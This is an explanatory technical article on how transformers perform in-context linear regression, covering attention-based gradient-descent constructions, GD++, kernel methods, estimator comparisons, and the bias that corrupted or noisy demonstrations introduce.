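# In-context learning as linear regression in transformers, and the bias caused by corrupted demonstrations

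## What is in-context linear regression, and what is a corrupted demonstration?

In-context learning is a trained neural network's ability to do a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, a large language model given a few French words with their English translations, and then one more French word, will usually continue with the English translation of that word. Each input-output pair in the prompt is called a demonstration, and the last input, whose output the model has to supply, is called the query.

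In-context linear regression is the same exercise with numbers. The model is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and the prompt is a list:

(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₙ, yₙ, x_query)

Each x is a vector of d numbers, and each y is a single number given by y = w·x, the sum of the products of matching entries of w and x. The weight vector w is the same for every pair but does not appear in the prompt. A good answer is a number close to w·x_query, and the n demonstrations are the only evidence about w in the prompt.

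### How the training prompts come about

Most work on the problem follows the method Garg, Tsipras and colleagues used in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). For each training prompt, they drew a fresh w and the inputs from zero-mean Gaussians in d = 20 dimensions, then computed the outputs. They trained a small transformer (12 layers, 9.5 million parameters) from scratch, without any text, to predict each y from the pairs before it, using squared error as the loss. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, so it covered 32 million different weight vectors.

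This is in-context learning because each prompt has a new w, so a model cannot store the answer in its weights. Garg and colleagues found that even the best match among the 32 million training vectors would leave an error of about 0.2 on a new task, while the trained model's error fell below 0.001 with 40 demonstrations. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) formalize the idea in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. An ordinary fitting procedure also counts as an in-context learner, since it takes pairs and returns predictions. The transformer is unusual because it acquires its procedure by training on random prompts instead of having someone write it.

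The setup varies between studies. The number of demonstrations in a test prompt, n, need not equal the number in each training prompt, N. Zhang and colleagues let the inputs have a general covariance matrix Λ, so the inputs can vary more in some directions than in others. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) draws inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and scores only the prediction for the query. Some studies put x and y together in one token (one position in the transformer's input), while others give each its own token.

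Researchers chose this simple task because they know the best possible answer to it, so they can measure how far a model's answer falls short and in which direction. They can't do this when they prompt a language model with five translated words, because nobody knows what the ideal response would be. The setting is still in use. *Context Collapse* (2026) adopts it as a controlled case that allows exact analysis, and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) reduces it to a single input with a slope and an intercept.

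### Least squares, ridge regression and a gradient step

The demonstrations (x, y) = (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) all fit the rule y = 2x, so the prediction for a query of x = 5 should be 10.

Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the w that minimises the sum of squared errors, Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)². Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the outputs in a vector y, and the solution is

w_OLS = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

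In one dimension, the OLS estimate is Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ². For the example, that gives (2 + 8 + 18) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 28/14 = 2. The estimate is also a weighted average of the slopes yᵢ/xᵢ, with weights 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14. The pair with the largest input therefore gets almost two thirds of the weight, which statisticians call its leverage. When a prompt has fewer demonstrations than dimensions, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and by convention OLS takes the shortest one.

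Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. It minimises Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖², where λ is a positive number, and its solution is

w_ridge = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

With λ = 1 the example gives 28/15, or about 1.87, because ridge regression shrinks the fit toward zero. Shrinkage makes the fit worse on exact data, but it is the right choice when the labels are noisy. Suppose w comes from a zero-mean Gaussian with variance τ² in each direction, and each label carries Gaussian noise of variance σ². The most probable w, given the demonstrations, minimises Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²/σ² + ‖w‖²/τ². Multiplying by σ² gives ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². Because the prior and the noise are both Gaussian, the most probable w is also the average one, and predicting with the average minimises the expected squared error. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*,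 used this predictor as their benchmark for noisy prompts, as did *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023). As the noise goes to zero, so does λ, and ridge regression becomes OLS.

Gradient descent reaches a fit in steps. Start from some w, often zero, and move it in the direction that lowers the average squared error fastest:

w_new = w − η · (1/n) Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ.

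The step size η is the learning rate. Starting from zero, one step on the example gives η · 28/3. With η = 0.1 that is 0.93, a second step gives 1.43, and further steps approach 2. With η = 3/14, a single step gives exactly 2. In many dimensions, one step generally can't recover w exactly. Zhang and colleagues note that one step from zero with η = 1 gives roughly Λw instead of w, because the inputs enter the sum twice. If the inputs vary more in one direction than another, no single learning rate recovers w in every direction in one step.

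A transformer need not compute any of these, but we can still hold the demonstrations fixed, vary the query and record the output. If the output is a linear function of the query, its weight vector is the model's effective predictor, and we can compare it with w, w_OLS or w_ridge. Trained transformers come close to least squares on clean prompts.

A fitted predictor can go wrong through variance or bias. If we separately fit many prompts that share a true slope w = 2 but differ in their inputs and noise, one might give a slope of 1.9 and another 2.1, with an average of 2 across all prompts. That scatter is variance, and it shrinks as each prompt gets more demonstrations. If the average were 1.7 instead, the gap of 0.3 would be bias. Ridge regression accepts a little bias in exchange for less variance, and its bias fades as demonstrations accumulate because XᵀX grows while λ stays fixed. Corruption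 can cause a bias that stays the same size however many demonstrations of the same kind the prompt contains.

### Attention, with and without the softmax

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, each a vector, and attention moves information between them. Fixed matrices, learned in training, turn each token into three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. (This query vector differs from the query at the end of the prompt, though the last token produces a query vector too.) To update a token, the attention layer takes the inner product of that token's query with every token's key, giving one score per token. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The layer then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results to the token.

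Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. In the running example, the keys are the inputs 1, 2, 3, the values are the outputs 2, 4, 6, and the query is 2, so the right answer is 4. The scores are 2, 4 and 6. The softmax turns them into weights of about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, and the weighted sum is 5.7. A softmax-weighted sum always stays within the range of the values, so for a query of 5 softmax attention could not output the right answer, 10. Linear attention gives 2·2 + 4·4 + 6·6 = 56. This is too large by a factor of Σxᵢ² = 14, but it is exactly proportional to the query and has no upper limit.

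Von Oswald and colleagues say their attention layer differs from a standard one only in omitting the softmax. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, also drop the feed-forward and normalisation layers that sit between attention layers in ordinary transformers. They prove that the resulting model's output is always a linear function of the query input, regardless of the number of layers. These simplifications allow exact mathematical results, but they make the models somewhat different from the ones people use.

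### Six kinds of corruption

A demonstration is clean if its output follows the rule used to score the query. It is corrupted if noise, another rule or an adversary has altered its input or output. The query is always scored against its clean answer, w·x_query.

| Kind | What happens to the pairs | (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) might become |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-mean label noise | y = w·x + ξ, where ξ averages zero | (1, 2.3), (2, 3.6), (3, 6.1) |
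| Constant label offset | y = w·x + b, with the same b each time | (1, 3), (2, 5), (3, 7) |
| Second rule | y = v·x for a fraction ε of the pairs | (1, 2), (2, −2), (3, 6) |
| Noise in the inputs | the prompt holds x + u, but y = w·x | (1.2, 2), (1.7, 4), (3.1, 6) |
| Errors correlated with the inputs | y = w·x + e, where e tends to rise or fall with x | (1, 1.5), (2, 4), (3, 6.5) |
| Adversarial replacement | someone picks x, y or both to steer the answer | (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, −30) |

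Label noise and offsets are easy to confuse. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, tested six noise distributions, including the exponential and the Poisson, and classified both as symmetric noise. But neither distribution produces negative values, so as written they raise the labels on average, and those two tests combine noise with an offset.

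The offset also shows that whether demonstrations are corrupted depends on how the query is scored. The pairs (1, 3), (2, 5), (3, 7) fit the line y = 2x + 1 perfectly, so they would be clean in a study where every prompt has its own intercept, as in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*. You can't tell from the prompt alone whether they are corrupted.

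Demonstrations that follow a second rule are an example of what statisticians call contamination. In Huber's contamination model, a fraction ε of the pairs comes from another distribution, which can be anything, and no method can have bounded error unless ε is below one half. *Robust Linear Regression for General Feature Distribution* (2022) represents the corruption as an extra term b in the label, chosen by an adversary who knows the distributions but not the particular draws. For a second rule v, b is (v − w)·x, so the error depends on the input. In the table, v is −1, and the label at x = 2 is off by −6.

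Whether the label error depends on x changes what even the best method could achieve. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, lay out the cases for Gaussian inputs and label noise of standard deviation σ:

- If the corrupted pairs may have arbitrary inputs and labels, the best achievable error is of order σ(√(d/n) + ε). The second term does not shrink with n.
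- If only labels are corrupted, and without regard to x, the error can go to zero with enough data, even for a very large ε.
- If only labels are corrupted but the corruption may depend on x, the error can still go to zero, though only at a logarithmic pace in n. The method that achieves this leans on pairs with large inputs, where a given label error does less damage to the slope.

For the last of these, they also give strong evidence that no algorithm with a reasonable running time gets below order σε in high dimension. A transformer's pass over a prompt runs in reasonable time, so the same limit presumably applies to it.

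Noise in the inputs makes the regression error correlated with the observed inputs. If the prompt contains x̃ = x + u and the label is w·x, then y = w·x̃ − w·u, and the error −w·u is correlated with x̃ because both contain u. Economists call this kind of correlation endogeneity. Besides measurement error, it can come from an omitted variable, or from x and y influencing each other. Liang, Balasubramanian and Lai (2024), in *Transformers Handle Endogeneity in In-Context Linear Regression*, note that earlier work on transformers and linear regression had assumed there was no endogeneity, although it makes OLS biased at any sample size.

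Unlike all of these, an adversary has a goal. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies hijacking attacks, in which an attacker who knows the query alters demonstrations until the model outputs a number the attacker chose. It separates attacks on the label, the input and both, and counts how many pairs the attacker may change.

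### Between prompts or inside one

Much of the literature on "noisy" in-context regression concerns noise that varies from prompt to prompt. Vladymyrov and colleagues describe their training data as corrupted with different levels of noise, but all pairs in a prompt share one level, so the difficulty is to estimate a single number per prompt. With standard Gaussian inputs and weights, and many more demonstrations than dimensions, the ideal ridge fit is roughly the OLS fit multiplied by n/(n + σ²). For 20 demonstrations and σ² = 5, the multiplier is 0.8. The noise level changes only the overall amount of shrinkage, and every pair is still weighted equally.

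Corruption within one prompt is a different problem, because no choice of λ helps much. If (1, 2) and (2, 4) are exact and the third label is far off, λ shrinks the whole fit and cannot single out the third pair. If we knew each pair's noise variance σᵢ², we could use weighted least squares, which divides each squared error by σᵢ² and so gives noisier pairs less weight. *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise* (2018) traces the method to Aitken in 1936 and notes that plain OLS is inefficient for such data, meaning that its estimates scatter more than necessary, not that they are biased. If some pairs follow a second rule v, knowing the noise variances would not be enough either, since the task is to tell which pairs belong to which rule.

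The term "mixture of linear regressions", the subject of Jin, Balasubramanian and Lai (2024), *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions*, can mean either that each prompt follows one of several rules or that the pairs within a prompt follow different rules. A transformer's success on prompts that differ in how noisy they are is weak evidence of how it will do on a prompt in which one pair in five follows another rule. The evidence is even weaker if its pretraining distribution never contained such a prompt.

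## How can attention layers fit a linear model to the prompt?

To work out how corrupted demonstrations change a transformer's answer, we first need to know how attention can turn demonstrations into a prediction. In the running example, the output of linear attention was proportional to the query but 14 times too large. Suitable weight matrices scale the output by 1/14, and the layer then performs one step of gradient descent. This construction comes from von Oswald and colleagues.

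### One attention layer takes one gradient step

Start with gradient descent alone. From w = 0, one step on the average squared error of the demonstrations gives

w₁ = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

so the prediction for the query is

w₁·x_query = (η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_query).

The second formula multiplies each label by the inner product of its input with the query and adds up the results. Linear attention computes the same kind of sum, with the label as the value and the inner product as the score.

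The construction puts each pair into one token (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the query into a token (x_query, 0), so every token has an input slot and a label slot. The matrices are:

- The key matrix and the query matrix are identical. Both keep x and replace y with zero, so the score between two tokens is the inner product of their inputs.
- The value matrix turns (xᵢ, yᵢ) into (0, −yᵢ). If gradient descent starts from some other weight vector w₀, the value is (0, w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ), the error of w₀ on that pair.
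- The output matrix multiplies the sum by η/n.

The layer adds its result to the query's token, changing the label slot from 0 to −(η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_query). A final sign flip turns this into the prediction.

If η = 3/14 in the running example, then η/n = 1/14. For a query of 5, the scores are 5, 10 and 15. Multiplying them by the labels 2, 4 and 6 gives 10, 40 and 90, which add up to 140. Dividing by 14 gives 10, the least-squares answer.

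The step size 3/14 works because it equals n/Σxᵢ² for this prompt. If we double the inputs, the pairs (2, 4), (4, 8), (6, 12) still follow y = 2x, but the same layer returns a slope of 8. A trained layer has one step size for all prompts, so training can only choose the value that works best on average.

An error of δ in the i-th label moves the prediction by (η/n)·δ·(xᵢ·x_query), whether or not the label is plausible.

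### Separate tokens and the softmax

This layer differs from an ordinary transformer in two ways: each pair sits in a single token, and there is no softmax.

If x and y arrive in separate tokens, an extra layer can join them first. Its queries and keys use positional encodings, which are numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence, to make each x token attend to the next position and copy the label from there. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separate tokens, its loss matched the loss after one gradient step, not two, as we would expect if the first layer only copies labels. Training succeeded only when that first layer had a softmax.

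The softmax is harder to fit into the second layer. When a score s is small, its exponential is about 1 + s, so the softmax weights are nearly equal, with a slight tilt toward the higher scores. The equal part of the weights adds the average label to the output, which gradient descent would not do. A second attention head, running in parallel with the first, can remove this average. If the second head uses the opposite scores and the layer subtracts its output, the equal parts cancel and the tilts add together. The result is proportional to Σ yᵢ(sᵢ − s̄), where s̄ is the average score. This is close to a gradient step when the average input is near zero.

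Subtracting one softmax head from the other also means that raising every label in a corrupted prompt by the same constant leaves the output unchanged, because each head's weights add up to one and their differences add up to zero. With linear attention, a constant offset b adds (η/n)·b·Σ xᵢ·x_query to the prediction. In practice, two softmax heads only approximate a gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a trained layer with one softmax head fell well short of a gradient step, and that a second head closed much of the gap but not all of it.

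### Repeated steps and GD++

The layer updates the demonstrations as well as the query. After the first layer, the label slot of each demonstration holds yᵢ − w₁·xᵢ, the part of the label that w₁ fails to explain. A second layer with the same matrices then takes a gradient step on these leftovers. This is the same as a second step on the original problem, because

(w₁ + Δw)·xᵢ − yᵢ = Δw·xᵢ − (yᵢ − w₁·xᵢ).

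Improving w₁ on the original labels is the same as fitting a correction Δw to what remains of each label after subtracting w₁'s prediction. With η = 0.1 in the running example, the labels 2, 4, 6 become 1.07, 2.13, 3.20 after one layer and 0.57, 1.14, 1.71 after two. For a query of 5, the query's label slot goes from 0 to −4.67 and then to −7.16, approaching −10 with more layers. From the second layer on, the sum must exclude the query's token, because its label slot now holds a prediction.

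When von Oswald and colleagues trained networks with several linear layers, the networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. They traced the gain to a variant that they named GD++, in which each layer also changes the inputs:

xⱼ ← xⱼ − γ Σ xᵢ(xᵢ·xⱼ), or equivalently xⱼ ← (I − γXᵀX)xⱼ.

The same attention head can do both jobs. The value matrix passes x through along with the label, and the output matrix multiplies the input part by −γ.

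This helps because gradient descent is slow when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The eigenvalues of XᵀX measure that variation along d perpendicular directions, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest, κ, determines how slow gradient descent is. The GD++ update changes each eigenvalue λ into λ(1 − γλ)², which shrinks large eigenvalues more than small ones if γ is well chosen. Vladymyrov and colleagues set γ to one third of the inverse of the largest eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues start at 9 and 1, the ratio then falls layer by layer as follows:

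| Layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio κ | 9 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.07 | 1.003 |

At first each layer cuts the ratio by a roughly constant factor. Once the ratio is close to one, each layer roughly squares the remaining excess, so the number of correct digits doubles. After that, the inputs vary almost equally in all directions, and a single gradient step gives nearly the exact least-squares answer. Vladymyrov and colleagues use this to prove that GD++ reaches accuracy ε in a number of layers of order

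log κ + log log(1/ε).

Plain gradient descent needs on the order of κ·log(1/ε) steps. Second-order methods such as Newton's, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, typically need a number of steps that depends on log log(1/ε).

The values of γ depend only on the range of the eigenvalues, so one network can work for every prompt whose eigenvalues fall in that range. Least squares requires dividing by XᵀX, but linear attention can only multiply and add. GD++ avoids both this division and the step-size problem from the running example by multiplying the inputs until XᵀX is almost the same for every prompt, so that one fixed step size works for all of them.

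Vladymyrov and colleagues trained networks in the GD++ form on noise-free prompts with 20 demonstrations in 10 dimensions. The squared error was 1.77 with one layer, 0.019 with three, 0.0001 with four and about 3 × 10⁻¹² with seven. Beyond three layers, each extra layer cut the error by a factor of roughly 90 to 870, though the number of correct digits did not double each time. Networks with unrestricted weight matrices did about equally well, so restricting the weights to the GD++ form has little effect on accuracy when labels are exact.

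### Every linear layer carries a weight vector

GD++ is one particular choice of weights. Whatever the weights, a linear transformer's output is linear in the query, and the theorem of Vladymyrov and colleagues behind that fact also describes every layer along the way. After any number of layers, the tokens have the form

- demonstration: (Mxᵢ + yᵢu, a·yᵢ − w·xᵢ)
- query: (M·x_query, −w·x_query)

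Here M is a matrix, u and w are vectors, and a is a number. All four depend on the prompt but are the same for every token in it. Before the first layer, M is the identity, u and w are zero, and a is 1. At each depth, the query's label slot holds −w·x_query, so the current w is the network's effective predictor.

A linear attention layer computes one matrix from the demonstrations and multiplies every token by it. Stacking several layers multiplies these matrices together, which gives another single matrix. The query's label slot starts at zero, so its final value can only be a linear function of x_query.

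The theorem does not say that w is a good fit. For that we need to know how w changes from layer to layer. When the weight matrices are diagonal, the update has a familiar form. Let

g = Σ(a·yᵢ − w·xᵢ)xᵢ,

which is, up to a constant, the downhill direction for the squared error of w on the labels a·yᵢ. Then

u_new = Cu + Dg

w_new = (1 + s)w + Ag + Bu

where A, B, C and D are matrices and s is a number, all of which can depend on the prompt. With a = 1, u = 0, s = 0 and A = (η/n)I, this is plain gradient descent. In general u accumulates earlier gradients, much as the momentum term does in many optimisers, and A acts as a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the step differently in different directions.

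The number s is proportional to the sum of squares of the current labels, so a layer can shrink the whole fit by an amount that depends on how large the labels are. GD++ leaves this term out. Its changes to the inputs depend only on the inputs, so its prediction is a weighted sum of the labels with weights that don't depend on the labels. A GD++ network of any depth therefore cannot discount a label for being out of line with the others. In a linear transformer with the extra terms, the weights can at least depend on the labels, and Vladymyrov and colleagues found that such networks do better when noise levels differ between prompts.

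### From straight lines to curves

A linear transformer can't fit a curve. Vladymyrov and colleagues show that when demonstrations far outnumber dimensions, the cosine similarity between its label outputs and the square of an input coordinate is at most 0.1, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

One remedy is to change the inputs before attention compares them. A standard transformer can do this with the feed-forward networks between its attention layers, which process each token separately. If a feed-forward network replaces x with a vector of features m(x), the next attention layer takes a gradient step on a model that is linear in those features. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves, with 10 demonstrations per prompt. The trained transformer's predictions closely resembled those of a feed-forward network whose last layer takes one gradient step on the demonstrations.

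The other remedy is to change the scores. A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that equals the inner product of some features of x and x′, and it can stand in for the ordinary inner product. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, prove that if the attention scores are the values of a kernel, each layer performs

f_new(x) = f(x) + r Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))K(x, xᵢ),

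where r is a step size. This is gradient descent on the function f itself, with no weight vector. For example, the demonstrations (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) follow y = x², and the kernel K(x, x′) = (x·x′)² suits them. For a query of 5 the scores are 25, 100 and 225. Multiplying by the labels and adding gives 2,450, and a step size of 1/98 turns this into 25, the right answer. With the ordinary inner product as the kernel, the formula reduces to the linear construction.

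The kernel has to suit the data. If the labels come from a Gaussian process (a random function whose values at different inputs are correlated according to a kernel) and the attention scores use the same kernel, the prediction approaches the best possible one as the number of layers grows. Cheng, Chen and Sra show that the construction is a stationary point of the loss when the layers may not alter the inputs, so a network already at those weights would stay there during training. This does not prove that training reaches those weights from a random start, but in their experiments it consistently did.

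### Multiplying and dividing in a standard transformer

Akyürek and colleagues' constructions use standard transformers, with softmax attention, feed-forward networks and layer normalisation, and put x and y in separate tokens. They first show that one layer can do any one of four basic operations on the numbers stored in the tokens: copying from an earlier token, multiplying, dividing, and adding after a linear transformation.

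- For copying, the softmax can put nearly all its weight on one chosen position if the scores are extreme enough.
- For multiplication, the feed-forward network uses the GeLU, a smooth curve that bends near zero. For small a and b, √(π/2)·(GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b)) is close to a·b. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 it gives 0.0195 instead of 0.02.
- For addition, the bend is a nuisance, so the construction adds a very large number first. The GeLU is almost a straight line there.
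- For division, it uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation.

A gradient step on one demonstration takes nine operations in sequence. The network copies x next to y, computes w·x, subtracts y, multiplies by x, and so on, until it has the new w and its inner product with the query. The size of each token only needs to grow in proportion to d.

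The second construction computes ridge regression exactly, by adding one demonstration at a time. Its core is the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates the inverse of a matrix A when we add xxᵀ to it:

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹xxᵀA⁻¹)/(1 + xᵀA⁻¹x).

In the running example with λ = 1, the inverse starts at 1. Adding x = 1 gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, adding x = 2 gives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and adding x = 3 gives 1/6 − 1/10 = 1/15. Multiplying by Σxᵢyᵢ = 28 gives 28/15, the same ridge estimate as before. Each update divides only by a single number, which layer normalisation can do. However, each token must hold a d × d matrix, so the token's size grows with d².

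### The exact answer in two layers

With a single input variable, a much smaller network can reach the closed-form solution, meaning the exact least-squares formula instead of a series of steps toward it. The least-squares line with an intercept is

ŷ = ȳ + (C/V)(x_query − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the labels. In the running example x̄ = 2, ȳ = 4, V = 2/3 and C = 4/3, so a query of 5 gives 4 + 2·3 = 10.

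*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) gives an approximate construction with two layers of linear attention, two heads and only four numbers per token. The averages include the query's own token, so the approximation is good only with many demonstrations. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026), uses a mask to exclude the query's token from the layer's sums.

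The first layer subtracts the averages, which leaves the query's token with 5 − 2 = 3 in the input slot and 0 − 4 = −4 in the label slot. In the second layer, one head computes −C·3 = −4 for the label slot, and the other writes V and −V into two spare slots. Because the network has already scaled the data down, V and −V dominate the standard deviation, so layer normalisation divides everything by V, up to a known constant, and the head's −4 becomes −6. Adding this to the −4 already in the label slot gives −10, and a sign flip gives 10.

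Hagiwara then trained ten networks of this size on prompts with 50 noisy demonstrations each. The training target was the least-squares prediction, and a penalty pushed unneeded output weights toward zero. The best network's average squared distance from that prediction was 0.000058. Hagiwara also ran gradient descent on the slope alone, with the averages already known. At the best of five step sizes, its error was 0.0426 after one step and 0.000061 after four, about the same as the two-layer network's.

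One step of gradient descent does badly because V differs from prompt to prompt. With 50 standard Gaussian inputs, V scatters around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A step size tuned for V = 1 leaves a fraction 1 − V of the slope uncorrected, and the average of (1 − V)² is about 0.04. Dividing by the actual V removes this error at once. The comparison covers only plain gradient descent. GD++ was designed for this kind of mismatch and might have needed fewer steps.

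The experiment is weaker evidence about how the trained networks get their answers. If a network divides by V through layer normalisation, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second layer should track 1/V across prompts. The correlation was above 0.9 in only two of the ten networks, including the most accurate one. The second most accurate network, with an error of 0.00009, had a correlation of 0.46, so it probably reached nearly the same answer some other way. Hagiwara also suggests that the networks may learn the closed form because they have too few layers to take enough gradient steps, in which case larger networks might not learn it.

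### What a network can represent and what training finds

Most of these constructions prove that some setting of the weights computes a given estimator, but they give little evidence about which setting training will find. The match is best supported for a single linear attention layer, where von Oswald and colleagues found that training recovers the constructed matrices up to a rescaling. For five layers, the construction reproduces the trained network's predictions almost perfectly with ten tuned numbers (a step size and a γ per layer). But averaging the trained and constructed weights raised the loss with five layers, though not with one, so it is unclear whether the deeper network uses the same algorithm or only gives similar predictions.

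The constructions for standard transformers are further from what training produces. Akyürek and colleagues describe them as upper bounds on the number of layers and hidden units needed. Repeating the nine-operation chain for 40 demonstrations would take several hundred layers, but their trained 16-layer networks came close to least squares on prompts of that length, so those networks must use a method that needs fewer layers.

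Another way to describe in-context learning applies to any transformer, trained or not. It treats the prompt as a temporary change to the weights of the feed-forward network. Suppose the feed-forward network first multiplies its input by a matrix W. Let f be that input when the block (an attention layer plus its feed-forward network) receives the query alone, and g the input when it receives the demonstrations too. Define

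ΔW = W(g − f)fᵀ/‖f‖².

Then (W + ΔW)f = Wg, so the changed weights do for the query alone what the original weights do for the query with its demonstrations. ΔW has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row. Dherin and colleagues showed this in 2025 for the last token and the first block. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token and every block, with layer normalisation and with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The skip connections also require a change to the final bias vector. In a five-layer transformer trained on in-context linear regression, the original model's predictions with demonstrations closely matched the changed model's predictions without them throughout training.

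The agreement is expected because the formula is an algebraic identity that holds for any nonzero f. Both f and g depend on the query, so each new query needs its own ΔW, whereas a fitted weight vector w depends only on the demonstrations and is the same for every query. The identity is therefore compatible with least squares, ridge regression or a poor fit, and only measurements on trained networks can distinguish these cases.

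## Which estimator does a trained transformer use?

Researchers identify the estimator by comparing a model's effective predictor with the weight vectors that known estimators give for the same prompt. On clean prompts, deep transformers closely match ordinary least squares, but shallow ones don't. Even a deep transformer departs from least squares when another estimator does better on its pretraining distribution.

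### Deep models come close to least squares

Garg and colleagues compared their 12-layer transformer with least squares, with nearest neighbours (which averages the labels of the demonstrations closest to the query), and with a plain average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ as an estimate of w. They divided the squared error by d, so a model that always answers zero scores about 1. In 20 dimensions, the transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 demonstrations, where least squares makes no error, and 0.0006 with 40. Nearest neighbours and averaging did far worse. The expected error of averaging is (d + 1)/n, or about 0.53 with 40 demonstrations. A single linear attention layer computes this same average before any rescaling, so the 12-layer model must be doing something better.

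With fewer than 20 demonstrations, OLS returns only the part of w that lies in the directions the inputs cover. Garg and colleagues took the gradient of the model's output with respect to the query, the local version of the effective predictor, and found that it pointed almost exactly along this part of w. When they chose a query perpendicular to every input, so that the demonstrations contained no information about it, the model's prediction was close to zero.

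They also added noise of variance 1 to the labels at test time, although the model had seen only exact labels in training. The model's error again tracked that of least squares except near n = 20, where both peaked. For Gaussian inputs, noise gives the least-squares prediction an expected squared error of σ²d/(n − d − 1). With d = 20 and σ² = 1, that is 20 at n = 22 and about 1 at n = 40. A ridge penalty would have flattened the peak, but shrinkage would not have reduced the error on the exact labels used in training.

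Akyürek and colleagues measured the match more directly, in 8 dimensions. They computed the squared difference between their 16-layer model's predictions and each candidate estimator's. They also fitted a linear function to the model's answers on many queries and compared its weight vector with each estimator's. By both measures the model was within 0.01 of OLS for almost any number of demonstrations, and much further from nearest neighbours and a single gradient step.

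The estimator that best matched a transformer depended on the model's depth. On noise-free prompts, one-layer models were closest to one step of gradient descent, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more layers were closest to OLS. One likely reason that ridge regression matched models that were never given noisy data is that a few gradient steps shrink the fit in much the same way. After k steps from zero with learning rate η, gradient descent has recovered a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ of the weight in a direction where the inputs have variance λ. It recovers the least in low-variance directions, which are also the ones ridge regression shrinks most.

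### One trained layer shrinks even clean fits

For a single linear attention layer there is an exact answer. The layer's prediction is

(1/n) Σ yᵢ xᵢ·(W x_query),

where W is a d × d matrix fixed by training. Suppose the weight vectors have variance τ² in each direction, the label noise has variance σ², and each training prompt contains N demonstrations. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* proves that the training loss then has a single minimum, at

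W = [((N + 1)/N) Λ + ((tr Λ + σ²/τ²)/N) I]⁻¹,

where tr Λ is the sum of the input variances over all directions. Zhang and colleagues and, separately, Ahn and colleagues had already proved the noise-free case in 2023, and Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma proved a similar result for inputs that vary equally in every direction. The proof covers a simplified layer, with some entries of the attention matrices held at zero.

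For unit-variance inputs without noise, the formula reduces to

W = N/(N + d + 1) · I.

With N = 40 and d = 20, the factor is 40/61, or about 0.656. On average, the layer returns about two thirds of the correct value, even though the labels are exact and the prompt contains enough demonstrations to determine w completely.

To see why, write S = XᵀX/N for the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the prompt. Since yᵢ = w·xᵢ, the average of yᵢxᵢ is Sw, and if we multiply it by a constant c, the expected squared error on a new query is

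E‖cSw − w‖² = (c²(N + d + 1)/N − 2c + 1)‖w‖².

For Gaussian inputs, S averages to the identity and S² averages to (N + d + 1)/N times the identity. The extra (d + 1)/N arises because S varies from prompt to prompt. A smaller c reduces the error from this variation, so the best value is c = N/(N + d + 1). If S were exactly the identity in every prompt, c = 1 would be best.

For N = 40 and d = 20, the error is 0.344‖w‖², compared with 0.525‖w‖² for c = 1. Bias accounts for 0.119 of this error and scatter for 0.226. On Garg and colleagues' scale, the one-layer model's error is therefore about 0.34, compared with 0.0006 for 12 layers.

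Training sets the factor once, so longer test prompts can't remove the bias. On a prompt of 400 demonstrations, the error of a layer trained at N = 40 falls to 0.141‖w‖², while a layer trained at N = 400 reaches 0.050‖w‖². Even with unlimited demonstrations, the error of the layer trained at N = 40 never falls below 0.119‖w‖². The bias of ridge regression, by contrast, fades as demonstrations are added.

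When the inputs vary more in some directions than others, the layer shrinks the low-variance directions more. A component of w along a direction with input variance λ comes back, on average, multiplied by

Nλ/(Nλ + λ + tr Λ + σ²/τ²).

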